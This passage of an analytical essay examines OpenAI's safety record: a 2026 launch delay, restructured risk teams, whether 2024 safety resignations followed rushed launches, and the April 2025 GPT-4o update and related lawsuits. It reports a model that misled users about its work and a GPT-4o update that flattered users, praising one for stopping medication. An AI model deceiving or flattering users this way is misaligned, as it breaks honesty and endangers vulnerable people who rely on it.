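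These are problems of alignment, the field Leike had led at OpenAI. In 2023 the company's written procedure covered only catastrophic risks, so a model that misled users about its work could have passed. In 2026 such behavior was enough for OpenAI to stop the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra a few weeks beforehand. A company that always put products first would have released the model with a warning and fixed it later.

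The circumstances made the decision easier, however. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the industry had just had a summer of AI systems behaving badly and that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. OpenAI could also keep offering its previous model. It had a similar fallback in May 2024, but the preliminary results for GPT-4o were good, so it is unknown whether OpenAI would have used the fallback if they had been bad. OpenAI shelved a model after a bad result in 2026, but there is no comparable case from the spring of 2024, and the company's attitude may have changed a great deal in between.

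In 2026, OpenAI split up the team that had tested GPT-4o that week and moved its work on biology and hacking into the teams that build the systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. The article makes a decent case for the change, since a central team's warnings can be filed and forgotten. People made a similar argument for absorbing the Superalignment team in 2024. Both changes carry a similar risk, because testers who report to the people building a model may find it harder to ask for a delay.

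### Exits without launches, and launches without exits

The best-known departures from OpenAI in 2024 don't fit very well with the idea that rushed launches drove safety staff out, because they aren't clearly clustered after those launches.

| Person | Departure | Last major launch before it |
|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | 15 February | Preview of Sora, the same day |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | By 18 April | Preview of Sora, about two months earlier |
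| Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Announced 14 May | GPT-4o, one day earlier |
| Gretchen Krueger | Gave notice 14 May | GPT-4o, one day earlier |
| John Schulman | August | First release of Advanced Voice Mode, about a week earlier |
| Miles Brundage | October | Wide release of Advanced Voice Mode, about a month earlier |

Saunders, Kokotajlo, Brundage and Schulman did not give a launch as their reason for leaving. Saunders resigned the day OpenAI previewed Sora, its video generator, but nobody has suggested that Sora was the reason. No major launch came shortly before Kokotajlo or Brundage left. Schulman, a co-founder who joined Anthropic, said he wanted to concentrate on safety research and hands-on technical work.

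The timing of Krueger's resignation is the hardest to explain as coincidence. She wrote on 22 May that she had given notice on 14 May, a few hours before she heard about Sutskever and Leike, and that she had decided independently. So at least two separate decisions to leave became known to the company or the public the day after the launch. But her stated concerns were about how OpenAI made decisions and held itself accountable, and people may wait for a busy week to end before they give notice.

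Departures were also frequent enough that some could have fallen near a launch by chance. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left by late August 2024. If twelve people left independently, each with a 5% chance of leaving within a day of a launch, the chance that at least one would do so is about 46%. A steady loss of staff over many months fits a lasting disagreement better than anger at one product, although some people probably left because their team's leaders had.

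No safety leader of Leike's rank is known to have resigned in the week after the hurried launches of o1, Deep Research, GPT-4.1 or o3. But Murati, research chief Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, who led the team still refining o1, all announced their exits on 25 September 2024, 13 days after o1 and one day after the wide release of Advanced Voice Mode. Murati's spokesperson denied that rushed releases had played any role and said Murati had felt that, after "big wins", it was the right time to leave. People like to finish a project before they leave, which could explain why others left just after a launch. It doesn't fit Sutskever, who had been away from the office for six months.

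Murati's exit also shows how much the result depends on definitions. A safety leader resigned within a week of one of three launches that staff said OpenAI had rushed: GPT-4o, o1 and o3. The count rises to two if the window is two weeks and Murati, who oversaw safety as well as products, is considered a safety leader.

Nobody can estimate how much a rushed launch raises the chance of a resignation from these cases, because there are so few and people chose them for already being famous. The cases can only rule out the simplest claims, since safety staff clearly left OpenAI when there was no launch to protest against, and OpenAI could rush a launch without losing a safety leader that week. Learning more would require the dates on which all safety staff gave notice, the length of testing for every launch, and a time window chosen before looking at either.

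### GPT-4o's later record

OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o after May 2024. An update released on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users and agree with them far too readily. According to Georgetown Law, the updated model praised one user's decision to stop taking medication and told another, who reported hearing radio signals through the walls, that it was proud of them. OpenAI withdrew the update four days after releasing it.

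OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had been keeping flattery in check. Expert testers said before the release that the model "felt slightly off", but OpenAI went ahead because the users who tried it liked it. None of its pre-release tests measured flattery, although sycophancy was against its published rules for its models.

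This update is in some ways better evidence that OpenAI put products ahead of caution than the story of the May 2024 tests. OpenAI admitted that testers had doubts and that it had relied on user approval instead. The update also resembles, on a small scale, the problem the Superalignment team worked on, since training a model on people's approval goes wrong when people approve of the wrong things. But Georgetown Law goes too far in listing the end of that team among the steps that led to the update. The team studied future systems and didn't check ChatGPT releases, so it might not have caught the problem even if OpenAI had kept the team.

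The fault in the update came from training that OpenAI did almost a year after the May 2024 tests. The version OpenAI tested didn't have the fault, so the update isn't evidence that those tests failed. People call both versions GPT-4o, which makes it easy to blame the launch for anything the model did afterwards.

The same caution applies to the lawsuits, the best known of which is *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025. The plaintiffs use the rushed tests and the resignations to argue that OpenAI knew the model was dangerous and released it anyway. This is good advocacy because it lets them portray OpenAI as a company that ignored its own experts, as well as complain about its product. Lawyers were still filing similar complaints in 2026.

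These claims are still allegations. When a court decides early on whether a case may continue, it generally assumes the factual claims are true and asks whether they would be enough to win. A ruling that lets a case proceed therefore doesn't confirm anything about May 2024, and neither would a settlement. A jury could also find ChatGPT defective without deciding whether OpenAI had rushed the tests or why Sutskever left.

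Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, eleven months after the launch and two weeks before the update that made GPT-4o more flattering, so the update can't have contributed to his death. For the rushed week of testing to have contributed, the version he used must have shared a fault with the May 2024 version, and longer tests must have been likely to find it. The Preparedness tests weren't designed to find that kind of fault.

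The signs of emotional attachment that OpenAI noticed during early testing give the plaintiffs a better argument. The company could have studied them before the launch, but only if it had treated emotional reliance as a risk worth testing for.
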